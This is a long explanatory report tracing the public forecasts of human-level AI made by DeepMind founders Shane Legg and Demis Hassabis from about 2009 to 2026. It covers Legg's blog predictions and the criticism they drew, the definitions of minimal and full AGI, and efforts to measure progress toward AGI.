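# DeepMind's Founders on When Human-Level AI Will Arrive: Their Forecasts from 2010 to 2026

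## The founders, the company and the language of forecasts

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory. It grew out of DeepMind, a London company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can do. Most AI researchers then worked on narrower problems, and few would publicly predict when AGI might arrive. Legg and Hassabis have both made such predictions repeatedly over about sixteen years.

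Legg has kept to his forecast more closely than Hassabis has, although people often say that neither man has changed his. In September 2026 Legg still gave a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can typically do, by 2028, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story. In the second half of 2026 Hassabis expected AGI, which for him means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reported this as a narrowing of his earlier forecast.

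### The founders

Hassabis came to AI through games. He grew up in north London, taught himself to program at eight, and by 13 was the second-best chess player in the world for his age. After finishing school two years early, in 1992, he joined the games company Bullfrog Productions and wrote Theme Park, an amusement-park simulation that sold 15 million copies. He studied computer science at Cambridge and in 1998 started a studio, Elixir. It released its flagship game, a vast political simulation, in a pared-down version that got lukewarm reviews, and Hassabis closed the studio in April 2005. That year he began a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London (UCL), where he studied memory and imagination.

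Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 profile for The Economist's magazine 1843, presents all this as preparation. In the summer of 1997, a few months after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Hassabis told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human player of Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo did that in 2016. Charles Matthews, who ran a Go tournament that Hassabis entered at Cambridge, recalled that Hassabis, then 20, thought certain things had to be in place before he could enter AI at the level he wanted. Hassabis refused to speak to Hodson, so the account of a direct path from chess to AGI is partly other people's hindsight. But the Go remark shows that he named a distant technical goal years before he had any means of reaching it.

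Legg, a New Zealander, was interested in general machine intelligence before he met Hassabis at UCL. By about 2002 he had worked for Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher with the same interest, and he later wrote a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in Switzerland. In *From academia to industry*, the abstract of a talk about the company's history, Legg wrote that the founders aimed to combine machine learning with systems neuroscience "to create artificial agents with general intelligence". He is now Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist. Since September 2026 he has also been managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, which *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) described as a forum for researchers from inside and outside Google on how AGI will affect society. He leads it with Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president.

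Suleyman had known Hassabis since their school years and was not a researcher. He had left Oxford, helped to found a telephone counselling service for young Muslims and worked on human-rights policy for the mayor of London. At DeepMind he led the health division from 2016. He later co-founded the AI company Inflection, and in March 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that he would run Microsoft AI, its new consumer AI organisation. A reorganisation in 2026 narrowed that job to frontier models (the most capable current ones) and superintelligence, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft revamps Copilot structure elevating former Snap exec*. He still held the title of chief executive at the start of December, when The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) reported his view that companies should not build AI they cannot align, meaning reliably control. Suleyman plays little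 further part in this report because the claim about an unchanging forecast concerns Legg and Hassabis.

### The company

Hassabis officially founded DeepMind on 15 November 2010, but he had shown its name publicly three months earlier, on a slide at the Singularity Summit near San Francisco. The "singularity" is the runaway self-improvement that some futurists expect to follow AGI. According to Hodson, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference. He got it, and Thiel put in £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind went on to raise. Thiel had told the previous year's summit that his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long. Anyone raising money from him therefore had a reason to sound optimistic about dates, which is relevant when reading the early forecasts.

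Google bought the company in January 2014 for $600 million. One person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the two sides had also signed an agreement placing DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might be created, under an ethics board. Another source said all three founders sat on that board. If these accounts are right, the founders took AGI seriously enough to bargain over who would control it, which is better evidence of their belief in it than a conference talk. The agreement doesn't show when they expected AGI, since it would apply whether AGI took ten years or fifty.

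In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its in-house AI research group, and Hassabis ran the combined unit as chief executive. He and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, told employees in *Google DeepMind* that the change would speed up the company's progress in AI. Legg stayed involved in the research. In a message that Google DeepMind (2023) posted, Hassabis named him as one of five people who would decide the membership of a new scientific board. After the merger, any forecast from Hassabis or Legg came from inside the group building Google's largest models.

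The arrangement lasted until 5 August 2026, when Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would give up day-to-day management to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He would continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had spent more than 13 years at DeepMind and was its chief technology officer, took over the laboratory, including the Gemini models, the frontier research and the Gemini app. Nolan (2026) noted in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive.

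In his message Hassabis wrote that he had worked towards AGI all his life and now felt it was "close at hand", but he gave no year or probability. He was also explaining a change of job at an awkward time. Nolan reported that Google's next flagship model was months behind its June target, that senior researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Alphabet's shares fell by about 5 percent on the news. The phrase is some evidence of his mood, but it should not be counted as a forecast. His later figure of two to three years is a forecast, but he gave it as a chair who advises the laboratory and no longer runs it, so it does not commit Kavukcuoglu.

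### The term AGI and its standing around 2010

Legg suggested the name the field now uses, "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel thought it too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. He did not love Legg's suggestion, but he preferred it to the others and began to use it outside the book. He dates the book to 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* says he popularised the term in 2007.

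Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud applied it to systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could take over in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Goertzel and Pennachin's book was about breadth of ability, while Gubrud also cared about raw power and military usefulness. Neither description gives a clear test for whether a system qualifies, and people still disagree about it. In September 2026 the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia both announced that AGI had arrived, pointing to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Legg disagreed, as 凤凰网 reported.

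Around 2010, hardly anyone would have bothered to have that argument. *Artificial general intelligence or AGI a very short history* (2024), a sceptical column, places researchers with such ambitions on the fringe of AI until neural networks trained on large amounts of data began to succeed. The other talks at the summit where Hassabis introduced DeepMind give some idea of the company they kept. They included "AI against Aging" and "Replacing Our Bodies", while his was titled "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI". Hodson describes him stalling in his opening sentence just before he says "AGI", though the meaning of the pause may be a journalist's guess. It is more telling that a founder with this aim went looking for money at this conference.

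The same column blames Legg for bringing an old habit, promising that humanlike machines were about to arrive, into the new and successful kind of AI, and it treats "AGI" as branding. That is a fair description of what the term has since done for companies raising money, but it is a weaker explanation of Legg's own beliefs, because he suggested the name some eight years before DeepMind existed, to help a friend with a book title. Sincere belief and good marketing can go together, and after 2010 outsiders cannot fully separate them.

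Because AGI had low standing as a subject, people who wanted to discuss when it would arrive did so on personal blogs or before audiences of enthusiasts. The early record is therefore patchy and informal, and much of it consists of remarks that people made without expecting anyone to check them in 2026.

### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast of when something will happen spreads probability over many years. The single year that reaches a headline is a summary of that spread, and there are several ways to make the summary. Suppose that at the start of 2010 an engineer gives these odds (the case is made up) for the year in which a city's new tram line will open:

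| Year | Chance that it opens in that year | Chance that it has opened by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 10% | 10% |
| 2013 | 25% | 35% |
| 2014 | 20% | 55% |
| 2015 | 15% | 70% |
| 2017 | 10% | 80% |
| 2020 | 10% | 90% |
| 2030 | 10% | 100% |

The right-hand column gives the probability by a date, as Legg's "50 percent by 2028" does. The mode is 2013, the most likely year. The median is 2014, the year with even odds before and after, where the running total passes 50 percent. The mean is 2016, which the engineer gets by multiplying each year by its probability and adding the results. All of these describe the same opinion. If she quotes the mode to one reporter and the mean to the next, she will seem to have moved her forecast for the opening back three years, even though she hasn't changed her mind.

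The gap between the figures comes from the long tail of late years. If she moves the last 10 percent from 2030 to 2060, her mean rises to 2019, while the mode and the median stay the same. If she gives that 10 percent to "never", she no longer has a mean, because "never" can't be averaged with a year, but her median is still 2014. A forecaster can therefore repeat the same median for years while becoming much more or much less sure of it.

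A credible interval shows how sure she is by giving a range of years and the probability that the event falls within it. The engineer's 80 percent interval runs from 2013 to 2020, with a 10 percent chance of an earlier opening and a 10 percent chance of a later one. Another engineer with the same median and an 80 percent interval from 2013 to 2015 would be claiming to know much more. People rarely state this probability in interviews. When somebody says "five to ten years", the listener cannot tell whether the speaker gives that range a 50 percent chance or nearly 100 percent.

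A forecast can give a calendar date or a number of years from now. In 2010 the engineer could express her median as "2014" or as "in four years". If she says "in four years" again in 2013, her date has slipped to 2017. If she stands by 2014, she has to start saying "next year". Legg's best-known forecast gives a calendar year, whereas Hassabis has tended to give a range of years from the time he is speaking. "He has always said the same thing" would therefore mean that Legg's date had stayed fixed but that Hassabis's had moved later.

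The two current forecasts may be further apart than their dates suggest. Hassabis's two to three years from 2026 means 2028 to 2029, and Legg's year is 2028. But Legg gives even odds for his date, while Hassabis gives no probability, and Legg is forecasting minimal AGI, a lower bar than the one Hassabis has in mind. "By 2028" is also ambiguous, since it can mean before 2028 begins or before it ends. For someone reading in December 2026, the first deadline is about a year away and the second about two. Whether minimal AGI arrives by either deadline won't, on its own, show much about Legg's judgement, because he considered both outcomes equally likely.

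The usual claim about DeepMind's founders therefore has to be split into separate claims before anyone can check it. A forecast might keep the same wording, year or spread, or refer to the same level of AI, while changing in another of these respects. In the essay that opened the DeepMind Institute, which Curi quotes, Hassabis, Manyika and Legg wrote that researchers, including their own colleagues, "will likely change their minds" as new data comes in. A great deal of data has come in since 2010. Which of the two founders' forecasts stayed the same, in what sense, and was that because events supported them or for some other reason?

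## Shane Legg's written forecasts, 1999 to 2011

Legg's record is the easier of the two to check because he reviewed his predictions on his blog at the end of each year, and in 2009 he began to give numbers precise enough to compare with later ones. The sources for his forecast are those posts, one talk and two interviews. In them he mostly used the phrase "human level" AI, an older term for roughly what people now call AGI.

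### Where the date came from

Legg wrote in his end-of-2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, that for the last ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. In December 2010 he called this his longest-running prediction and dated it to 1999. But in October 2023 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he "first formed those beliefs around 2001", after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who forecast AI by extrapolating the growth of computing power. The book came out in 1999, so it could have prompted the forecast in either year.

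The 1999 date has better support than "around 2001". Legg wrote the first about a decade after the event and said the second more than twenty years after it. Both dates are recollections, and Legg's word is the only evidence for the forecast before about 2008.

Whichever year is right, Legg settled on 2025 before he became a researcher. According to his biography in an Oxford Martin School seminar notice, *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010), he trained in mathematics, worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies, and returned to academia in 2003. DeepMind was founded seven years later, so its need for investors can't explain why he first chose 2025, though it might have given him a reason to keep that date.

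On the podcast, Legg said he had taken from Kurzweil the idea that computing power and the quantity of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. This growth would make scalable algorithms, which keep improving with more computing power and data, increasingly valuable, so people would look for them and probably find some. Better algorithms would in turn make computers and data more valuable and attract more investment. From these trends, he worked out that during the 2020s developers should be able to train models on much more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. He expected big things to start happening around then, and eventually AGI.

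Legg's early writing supports only part of this account. In the 2009 post he wrote at length about computing power but never mentioned the amount of training data, which large language models had made one of the field's main concerns by 2023. He may have already been thinking about data and left it out of the post, or what worked later may have changed how he remembered his reasoning.

In Despres's undated *Interview with Shane Legg*, Legg also expected AI to pass the human level in the mid-2020s, "though many people won't accept that this has happened". He thought things would "get really crazy" at some point after that, between 2025 and 2040. He gave no probabilities. The interview probably took place in 2008 or 2009, since Legg cited his doctoral thesis, which he finished in 2008, and spoke of the 2010s as the next decade.

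### The Halloween scenario

Legg set out the dangerous version of this future on 31 October 2009, in a talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. The hosts were UKH+, a transhumanist group, whose members take an interest in using technology to go beyond human limits. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, described the last of the 43 slides, on which Legg listed three assumptions about the early 2020s:

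1. Desktop computers capable of a petaflop, or 10^15 calculations per second, would be widely available.
2. AI researchers would have established powerful algorithms that explain and replicate deep belief networks. These were a leading kind of neural network at the time, built in layers, with each layer learning to pick out patterns in the output of the layer below.
3. Scientists would understand fairly well how the brain does reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error which actions bring rewards.

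Wood thought the first assumption was a modest extrapolation that few people would dispute. Legg spent about 30 slides on the case for the second. Part of his evidence was MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI, which is a mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent agent. Marcus Hutter, Legg's doctoral supervisor, had devised AIXI. MC-AIXI had learned noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors, small mazes and a simple Pac-Man without being programmed with good strategies for any of them, and its developers were moving on to draughts. This was a sign of generality, but the games were tiny, and success at them gave little indication of how long it would take to reach human level.

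Legg based the third assumption on laboratory work and the opinions of people doing it. Researchers had bred genetically modified mice in which they could switch parts of the reward-learning system on and off to find out what each part did. He had asked several researchers whether they would understand the brain's version of reinforcement learning before 2020. They usually answered that they would, well before then, and that they already had a decent outline.

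Legg reasoned that if all three assumptions held, many groups would be working on brain-like designs for AGI. Some would get promising results and gain access to the best supercomputers, which by then would run at an exaflop, a thousand times faster than the petaflop desktops. An algorithm that was almost at human level on a desktop might then become superintelligent quite suddenly, with unpredictable consequences. Meanwhile, there would be "no practical theory of Friendly AI", meaning a framework that would keep any AI safe for humanity however intelligent it became.

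Wood thought it would be very hard to get researchers to move from AGI to Friendly AI, because groups in many countries were working independently. He considered it reckless to hope that AGI would take longer, given the progress he had just heard about. When an interviewer asked Legg in 2011 whether safety should come first, Legg called it "a bit of a chicken and egg issue", since nobody could make a system safe without some idea of how it would work.

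Legg gave no probability for the Halloween scenario, so it shouldn't count as a separate forecast of AGI in the early 2020s, a few years before the date he considered most likely. The talk is more useful as a first sketch of the argument he published two months later.

### The argument of December 2009

Legg wrote *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* as a postdoctoral researcher at UCL's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, having learned more about the brain that year than in any before. He began with hardware, plotting the speeds of the world's fastest computers over 50 years, as estimated on LINPACK, a test that times a machine solving large sets of equations. People had told him in 1990, and again in 2000, that exponential growth couldn't last another decade, and both times they had been wrong. He expected the growth to continue and the fastest machines to reach 10^18 calculations per second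 by 2020. A PC with two good graphics cards could already do about 10^13, and he had read that such cards sped up the training of large deep belief networks about a hundredfold.

Legg concluded that computing power would probably no longer decide whether AGI was possible, and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. More power would still help, because researchers could use it to search for algorithms and to run less efficient ones. He didn't estimate how much computation a human brain performs, so a reader can't tell when computers would be powerful enough.

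Some readers suspected that the brain had resources a computer lacked. Legg reported that a quantum physicist at UCL had looked into recent claims of quantum effects in the brain and thought they relied on assumptions that almost nobody in the field accepted. Another reader noted that the brain runs on about 30 watts. Legg answered that chips use much less energy when they run slowly, so many slow processors can outperform a few fast ones on the same power. Neurons fire only hundreds of times a second, and graphics chips were moving toward using many slower processors, though he granted that they were still many orders of magnitude away from the brain.

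He then turned to neuroscience, which he thought was revealing "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". The brain appeared to represent perception and action at several levels of detail, with a separate system for precisely timed movement. The underlying system was a reinforcement learner that used a method computer scientists already knew, called temporal difference learning. Such an agent predicts how much reward will come, and corrects the prediction whenever the next moment turns out better or worse than expected. A chess player might similarly revise her estimate of her chances after every move, without waiting for the end of the game.

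There was evidence for three versions of the method, actor-critic learning, Q-learning and Sarsa, and Legg expected researchers to resolve the matter within a year or so. In actor-critic learning, one component chooses actions and another scores them. Q-learning values each action on the assumption that the agent will make the best choices afterwards, while Sarsa bases the value on what the agent actually does next. The brain also seemed to switch between a model-free mode, which relies on habits built up by past rewards, and a model-based mode, which uses an internal picture of the world to work out an action's consequences.

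A reader who had gone through a fair number of neuroscience papers commented that nothing in them had seemed distinctly relevant to AGI. Legg answered that neuroscience findings were hints. People had often told him that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI, but if the brain depends on it, he said, a designer has good reason to include it. With each such hint, he wrote, "the space in which a working design is known to exist contracts exponentially". This is a good argument for studying the brain, but it is less help in setting a date, because nobody knew how large the space was to begin with or how many more hints would be needed.

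The largest gap in the design was the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which handles much of perception, language and planning. Legg called it the "really tough nut to crack". He expected scientists to have detailed maps of its wiring soon, but didn't find wiring very enlightening without a way to watch the cortex at work. He thought neuroscientists studying the cortex would be of little use to people building AGI for at least five years.

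He therefore expected machine learning to fill the gap. His guess was that within ten years researchers would have "hierarchical temporal generative models" powerful enough to do the cortex's job in an AGI. A generative model learns the structure of its data well enough to produce new examples. A hierarchical temporal one does this for events that unfold over time, at several levels of abstraction, as a listener follows sounds, words and the drift of a conversation all at once. Legg named several lines of work that might lead there:

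- deep belief networks, which he had discussed at Halloween;
- temporal graphical models, which chart how linked quantities influence one another as time passes;
- liquid computation, in which a signal ripples through a fixed tangle of connections and only the final readout has to learn;
- slow feature analysis, which looks in fast-changing input for whatever changes slowly, such as the identity of an object that moves across a camera's view.

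The whole forecast depended on this step, for which Legg had the least evidence. He called it a guess and said he hoped to spend most of the following year looking into it. To a reader who had sent him a plan for building AGI, he wrote that there were "still some serious mountains to be climbed" in the technical details of some key parts.

Legg's mode was still about 2025, but his mean was 2028. He added that he hadn't become more pessimistic. He had quantified his beliefs more systematically than before, and the probability he gave to the years from 2030 to 2040 raised the mean. His "90% credibility region" ran from 2018 to 2036. That month, the blogger Al Fin (2009) wrote in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* that Legg expected human-level AI "around the year 2025 to 2028", mistakenly presenting the mode and mean as the ends of a range.

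Legg could not have calculated 2025 from the argument in the post. If a substitute for the cortex existed by about 2019, the mid-2020s would be a reasonable date for a complete system, but he never estimated how long assembling one would take. He had also held the 2025 date for years before he learned the neuroscience, so what he learned in 2009 gave him new reasons, possibly good ones, for a belief he already had. This is weaker confirmation than if he had made a fresh estimate and reached the same year.

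### Carl Shulman's objection

In the first comment under the post, Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term risks of AI, questioned the width of Legg's 90 percent region, which ran from 2018 to 2036. He asked whether most people as clever as Legg, and as well informed about AI and neuroscience, would make similarly clustered predictions. Since they apparently wouldn't, Shulman argued, Legg needed a good explanation of why the others had reached different conclusions.

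Legg replied that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about its use for AGI and also thought about exponential growth in computing. Those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted that this was "quite likely a selection bias". Shulman then gave the counterexample of Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with strong expertise in both AI and neuroscience, who disagreed very strongly with Legg's estimates, especially the 90 percent one.

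"Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered. As Legg recalled, Tenenbaum came to the subject from cognitive science, which Legg thought unlikely to do much for AGI. Shulman asked how much cognitive science he had read. Legg said he had not read a lot, but what he had seen was usually "shaky and speculative" and closer to philosophy than to science. He said the solid answers were coming from machine learning and neuroscience.

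Shulman had the stronger argument in this exchange. Legg explained the disagreement by saying that Tenenbaum worked in the wrong field, but Legg, by his own account, hardly knew that field. Even if he was right about it, Tenenbaum's doubts were evidence that an informed person could look at the same progress and expect something else, and the usual response to such evidence is to widen the forecast's range. Outsiders also couldn't check the people who agreed with Legg, because, as he wrote further down the page, most AGI researchers he knew had almost no presence online and kept the term "AGI" out of their papers for fear that colleagues would call them cranks.

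Some people who already shared Legg's interests supported him. One commenter, Tim Tyler, had published an estimate in October 2008 that matched Legg's to the year. *Is the brain a reasonable AGI design?*, a short reply on the website of the Foresight Institute, which promotes future technologies, called Legg a leading AGI researcher, and its writer said that he tended to agree with Legg's analysis and predictions. Neither addressed Shulman's point about how sure Legg was entitled to be. Someone could accept 2025 as the most likely year and still find the range of 2018 to 2036 much too narrow.

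### The same 2028, with a later tail

Legg repeated the forecast in December 2010, a month after he, Hassabis and Suleyman officially founded DeepMind, and again on 31 December 2011. Between the two posts, he answered a questionnaire from an interviewer who was asking experts about the risks of AI.

| When | Likeliest year (mode) | Average year (mean) | What he gave about the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
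| December 2009 | 2025 | 2028 | 90% between 2018 and 2036 |
| December 2010 | 2025 | 2028 | log-normal distribution |
| 2011 interview | – | – | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| 31 December 2011 | 2025 | 2028 | log-normal distribution |

A log-normal distribution is a lopsided bell curve that rises fairly steeply and then trails off slowly over later years. In the last of these posts, which the interviewer read out to him on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Legg wrote that he was "once again" leaving his prediction unchanged. This is accurate if "prediction" means the mode and the mean.

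The upper end had moved later, however. In 2009 Legg gave at most 10 percent to everything outside his region, so he gave at most 10 percent to the years after 2036. In the 2011 interview he gave 10 percent to the years after 2050 alone. The early end stayed at 2018 and the middle year was the same, but someone planning around the 2011 forecast would have had to allow for a wait of almost forty years.

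The move looks larger given the conditions on the forecasts. The interviewer had told Legg to assume that no war or disaster would interrupt progress, and in December 2011 Legg made a similar assumption, that "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". He had stated no such condition in 2009. Excluding catastrophes removes one cause of long delays, so it should, if anything, bring the upper end closer. Legg gave no reason for the later date. He may have been responding to Shulman's criticism, or just answering a differently worded question with round numbers.

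The meaning of 2028 also changed. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a podcast episode, Legg said that people could find his forecast of a 50-50 chance by 2028 on his blog from 2009. The blog gives 2028 as the mean, and the even-odds forecast that people now quote comes from his 2011 interview. On a log-normal curve, the year with even odds always comes before the mean, so the 2009 numbers imply even odds about a year earlier than 2028. That difference is too small to matter much in a forecast this uncertain.

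Legg never set a precise threshold for human-level AI in these years. He wrote of "roughly" human-level AGI, and in the 2011 interview he called "human level" a rather vague term, because a machine would be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, but this definition doesn't specify how wide the range has to be for a machine to count as human-level. In 2009 he had predicted that when AGI arrived, sceptics would deny it. Without an agreed test, he and the sceptics could look at the same machine in 2025 or 2028 and disagree about whether he had been right.

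## Legg's restatements since 2023 and the idea of minimal AGI

In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an October 2023 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked Legg how to measure progress towards AGI. Legg defined AGI as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do, and possibly more. To check whether a system had reached it, he would start with a very broad collection of tests and a record of how well people do on each. Patel asked whether finishing the game Minecraft, or getting full marks on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, would be enough. Legg answered that no single task would be, because he needed to see that the system had no gaps.

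No collection of tests can cover everything people do, so Legg added a second stage in which people would look for a task that humans can typically do and the machine can't. If they tried hard and found nothing, he would conclude that AGI had probably arrived. He accepted that such a task might still exist, but thought it wouldn't matter in practice if nobody could find it.

In the same interview, Legg gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028. He considered the first step of his old argument complete, since developers could now train models on more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. He saw no "big walls" ahead, and thought several years of research would probably fix the known faults, including the lack of a human-like memory for specific events. When Patel asked for the most likely reason if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029, Legg said he didn't know. This is a little odd, since he thought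 that outcome was as likely as not. He did say that research often runs into unexpected problems, so he may have been allowing for obstacles he couldn't name. He may also have kept his old estimate even though he no longer had the specific doubts behind it.

TIME reported that Legg also gave a 70 percent chance that by 2028 he and others would have solved the problem of making powerful AI behave as its creators intend. Fortune (2025) wrote that he had "for decades" given 2028 as his median forecast for AGI, which overstates his consistency, since his explicit even-odds figure dates from 2011.

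### From a universal measure to a human one

Legg had earlier tried to define intelligence without referring to people. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts with an agent and an environment that take turns sending signals. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing, and the agent replies with an action. Almost any game, puzzle or job can be described this way. In the paper's example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. If they are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

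Legg and Hutter admitted every environment that a computer could simulate, provided its rewards never added up to more than 1. They defined an agent's universal intelligence as its expected reward in each of these environments, weighted and added together:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. Σ sums over all the permitted environments. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 20-bit program counts about a thousandth as much as one with a 10-bit program.

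The weighting follows Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Breadth also raises an agent's score. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, and usually repeats the best of them, would score higher.

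Nobody can use the formula directly, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to build a practical test from it and warned that this was "not straightforward". Another problem is that the formula gives so much weight to simple environments. Almost all environments need programs longer than 100 bits, but *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost completely on those that don't.

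Legg was most concerned about the choice of reference machine, the computer on which the shortest program has to run. If that computer has a built-in command for chess, then chess has a very short description and carries a lot of weight, so Deep Blue looks intelligent. In 2007 Legg and Hutter noted that switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, and that this number is small for reasonable machines. But the description's length is an exponent in the formula, so a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight about a millionfold. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped devise, is "entirely subjective".

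Legg told Patel that the reference machine was a free parameter and an unresolved part of the problem. He thought it natural to choose one that emphasises the environments people live in, and to take human intelligence as the reference point. People know what human intelligence is and that it is possible. It has also changed the world profoundly, and machines that matched it could do the cognitive work in the economy.

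These are good reasons to care about human ability, but they come from Legg's judgement about what matters, which the formula leaves open. His test also differs from the formula in a way that he didn't mention. The formula is a weighted sum, so strengths can make up for weaknesses, but a system fails the test if it lacks a single required ability. A model that speaks 150 languages but can't gradually learn a new job might outscore most people on a sum, even one weighted towards human environments, and still not be AGI by Legg's definition.

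### The three levels

In December 2025 the mathematician Hannah Fry interviewed Legg for Google DeepMind's podcast. He gave nearly the same definition as in 2023, but now said he sometimes called this threshold "minimal AGI". He also put two levels above it.

| Level | What the system can do | When Legg expected it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least the cognitive tasks that people can typically do | 50 percent by 2028 |
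| Full AGI | The full range of human cognition, including feats such as a new theory in physics or a great symphony | Three to six years after minimal AGI |
| Artificial superintelligence | As general as AGI, but far beyond what humans can do | No date |

Legg explained that he set the bar for minimal AGI at what people can typically do because a machine below that level would still fail at things we expect of people. If the bar were much higher, many people would fail to meet it, and he takes it for granted that people have general intelligence. He kept full AGI separate because a system that met the lower bar wouldn't prove that its developers knew how to produce exceptional thinking.

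Legg gave minimal AGI even odds of arriving by 2028. If it came that year, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034. He thought full AGI would come within a decade of the interview, but he gave no probability for this.

Superintelligence is the vaguest of the three. Legg said he had tried several times to define it and had found significant problems with every attempt. He was still sure that human intelligence is not the upper limit, and he argued this by comparing a brain with a data centre. The brain weighs a few pounds and uses about 20 watts. Its cells signal 100 or 200 times a second, and the signals travel at about 30 metres a second. A data centre can weigh millions of pounds and use 200 megawatts, with ten billion signals a second travelling at the speed of light. All four of its figures are higher than the brain's, by factors of between a million and a hundred million. The comparison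 makes it hard to believe that biology has reached a physical limit, but it doesn't show when superintelligence will arrive, because hardware also needs the right algorithms, as Legg had argued in 2009.

He also told Fry that the models of the time were poor at learning new skills over an extended period, as a person does in a new job, and at reasoning about images. For example, they had trouble working out which of two cars was bigger when one was further away, or counting the lines that met at one point of a diagram. He expected developers to fix these weaknesses over a number of years.

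His test had become more specific. In the first stage, the system might face thousands of tasks on which human performance was known, and failing any of them would mean failing the test. In the second, a team that could look inside the system would have a month or two, perhaps longer, to search for a failure.

In the interview, Legg guessed that minimal AGI was "probably about two or so" years away. That points to the end of 2027 and suggests that by "by 2028" he meant before 2028 begins. But in 2023 he had joked that someone would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong, which only makes sense if he has until the end of 2028.

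### Tests and claims in 2026

The word "typically" makes the definition loose. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), on which Legg is the last-named author, goes some way towards tightening it. The paper divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine them.

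Burnell and colleagues would give an AI system and a sample of people the same tasks under the same conditions, and then report what percentage of the people the system beats on each faculty. The sample would be representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The tasks would stay private so that developers couldn't train a system on the answers.

A system that scored above the human median on all ten faculties would roughly fit Legg's description of minimal AGI. One at the 99th percentile on all ten would be much closer to full AGI. It might still fall short because, as Burnell and colleagues note, no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability. For example, a sample of a few thousand adults probably won't include anyone as gifted as Einstein.

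If "typical" means the median, most people would fail Legg's standard for minimal AGI, even though he kept it low because many people would fail a higher one. Half of the sample beats the median on any one faculty, but far fewer people beat it on all ten. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would. People who are good at one tend to be good at others, so the actual share would be larger, but still well below half.

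In March 2026 nobody could yet have run the full assessment. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests, especially for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and judged them insufficient for reliably measuring AI's cognitive abilities. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a hackathon on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, to build the missing tests. Fifteen years earlier, Legg and Veness had warned that researchers could not reliably measure progress towards general machines without a more precise definition of intelligence.

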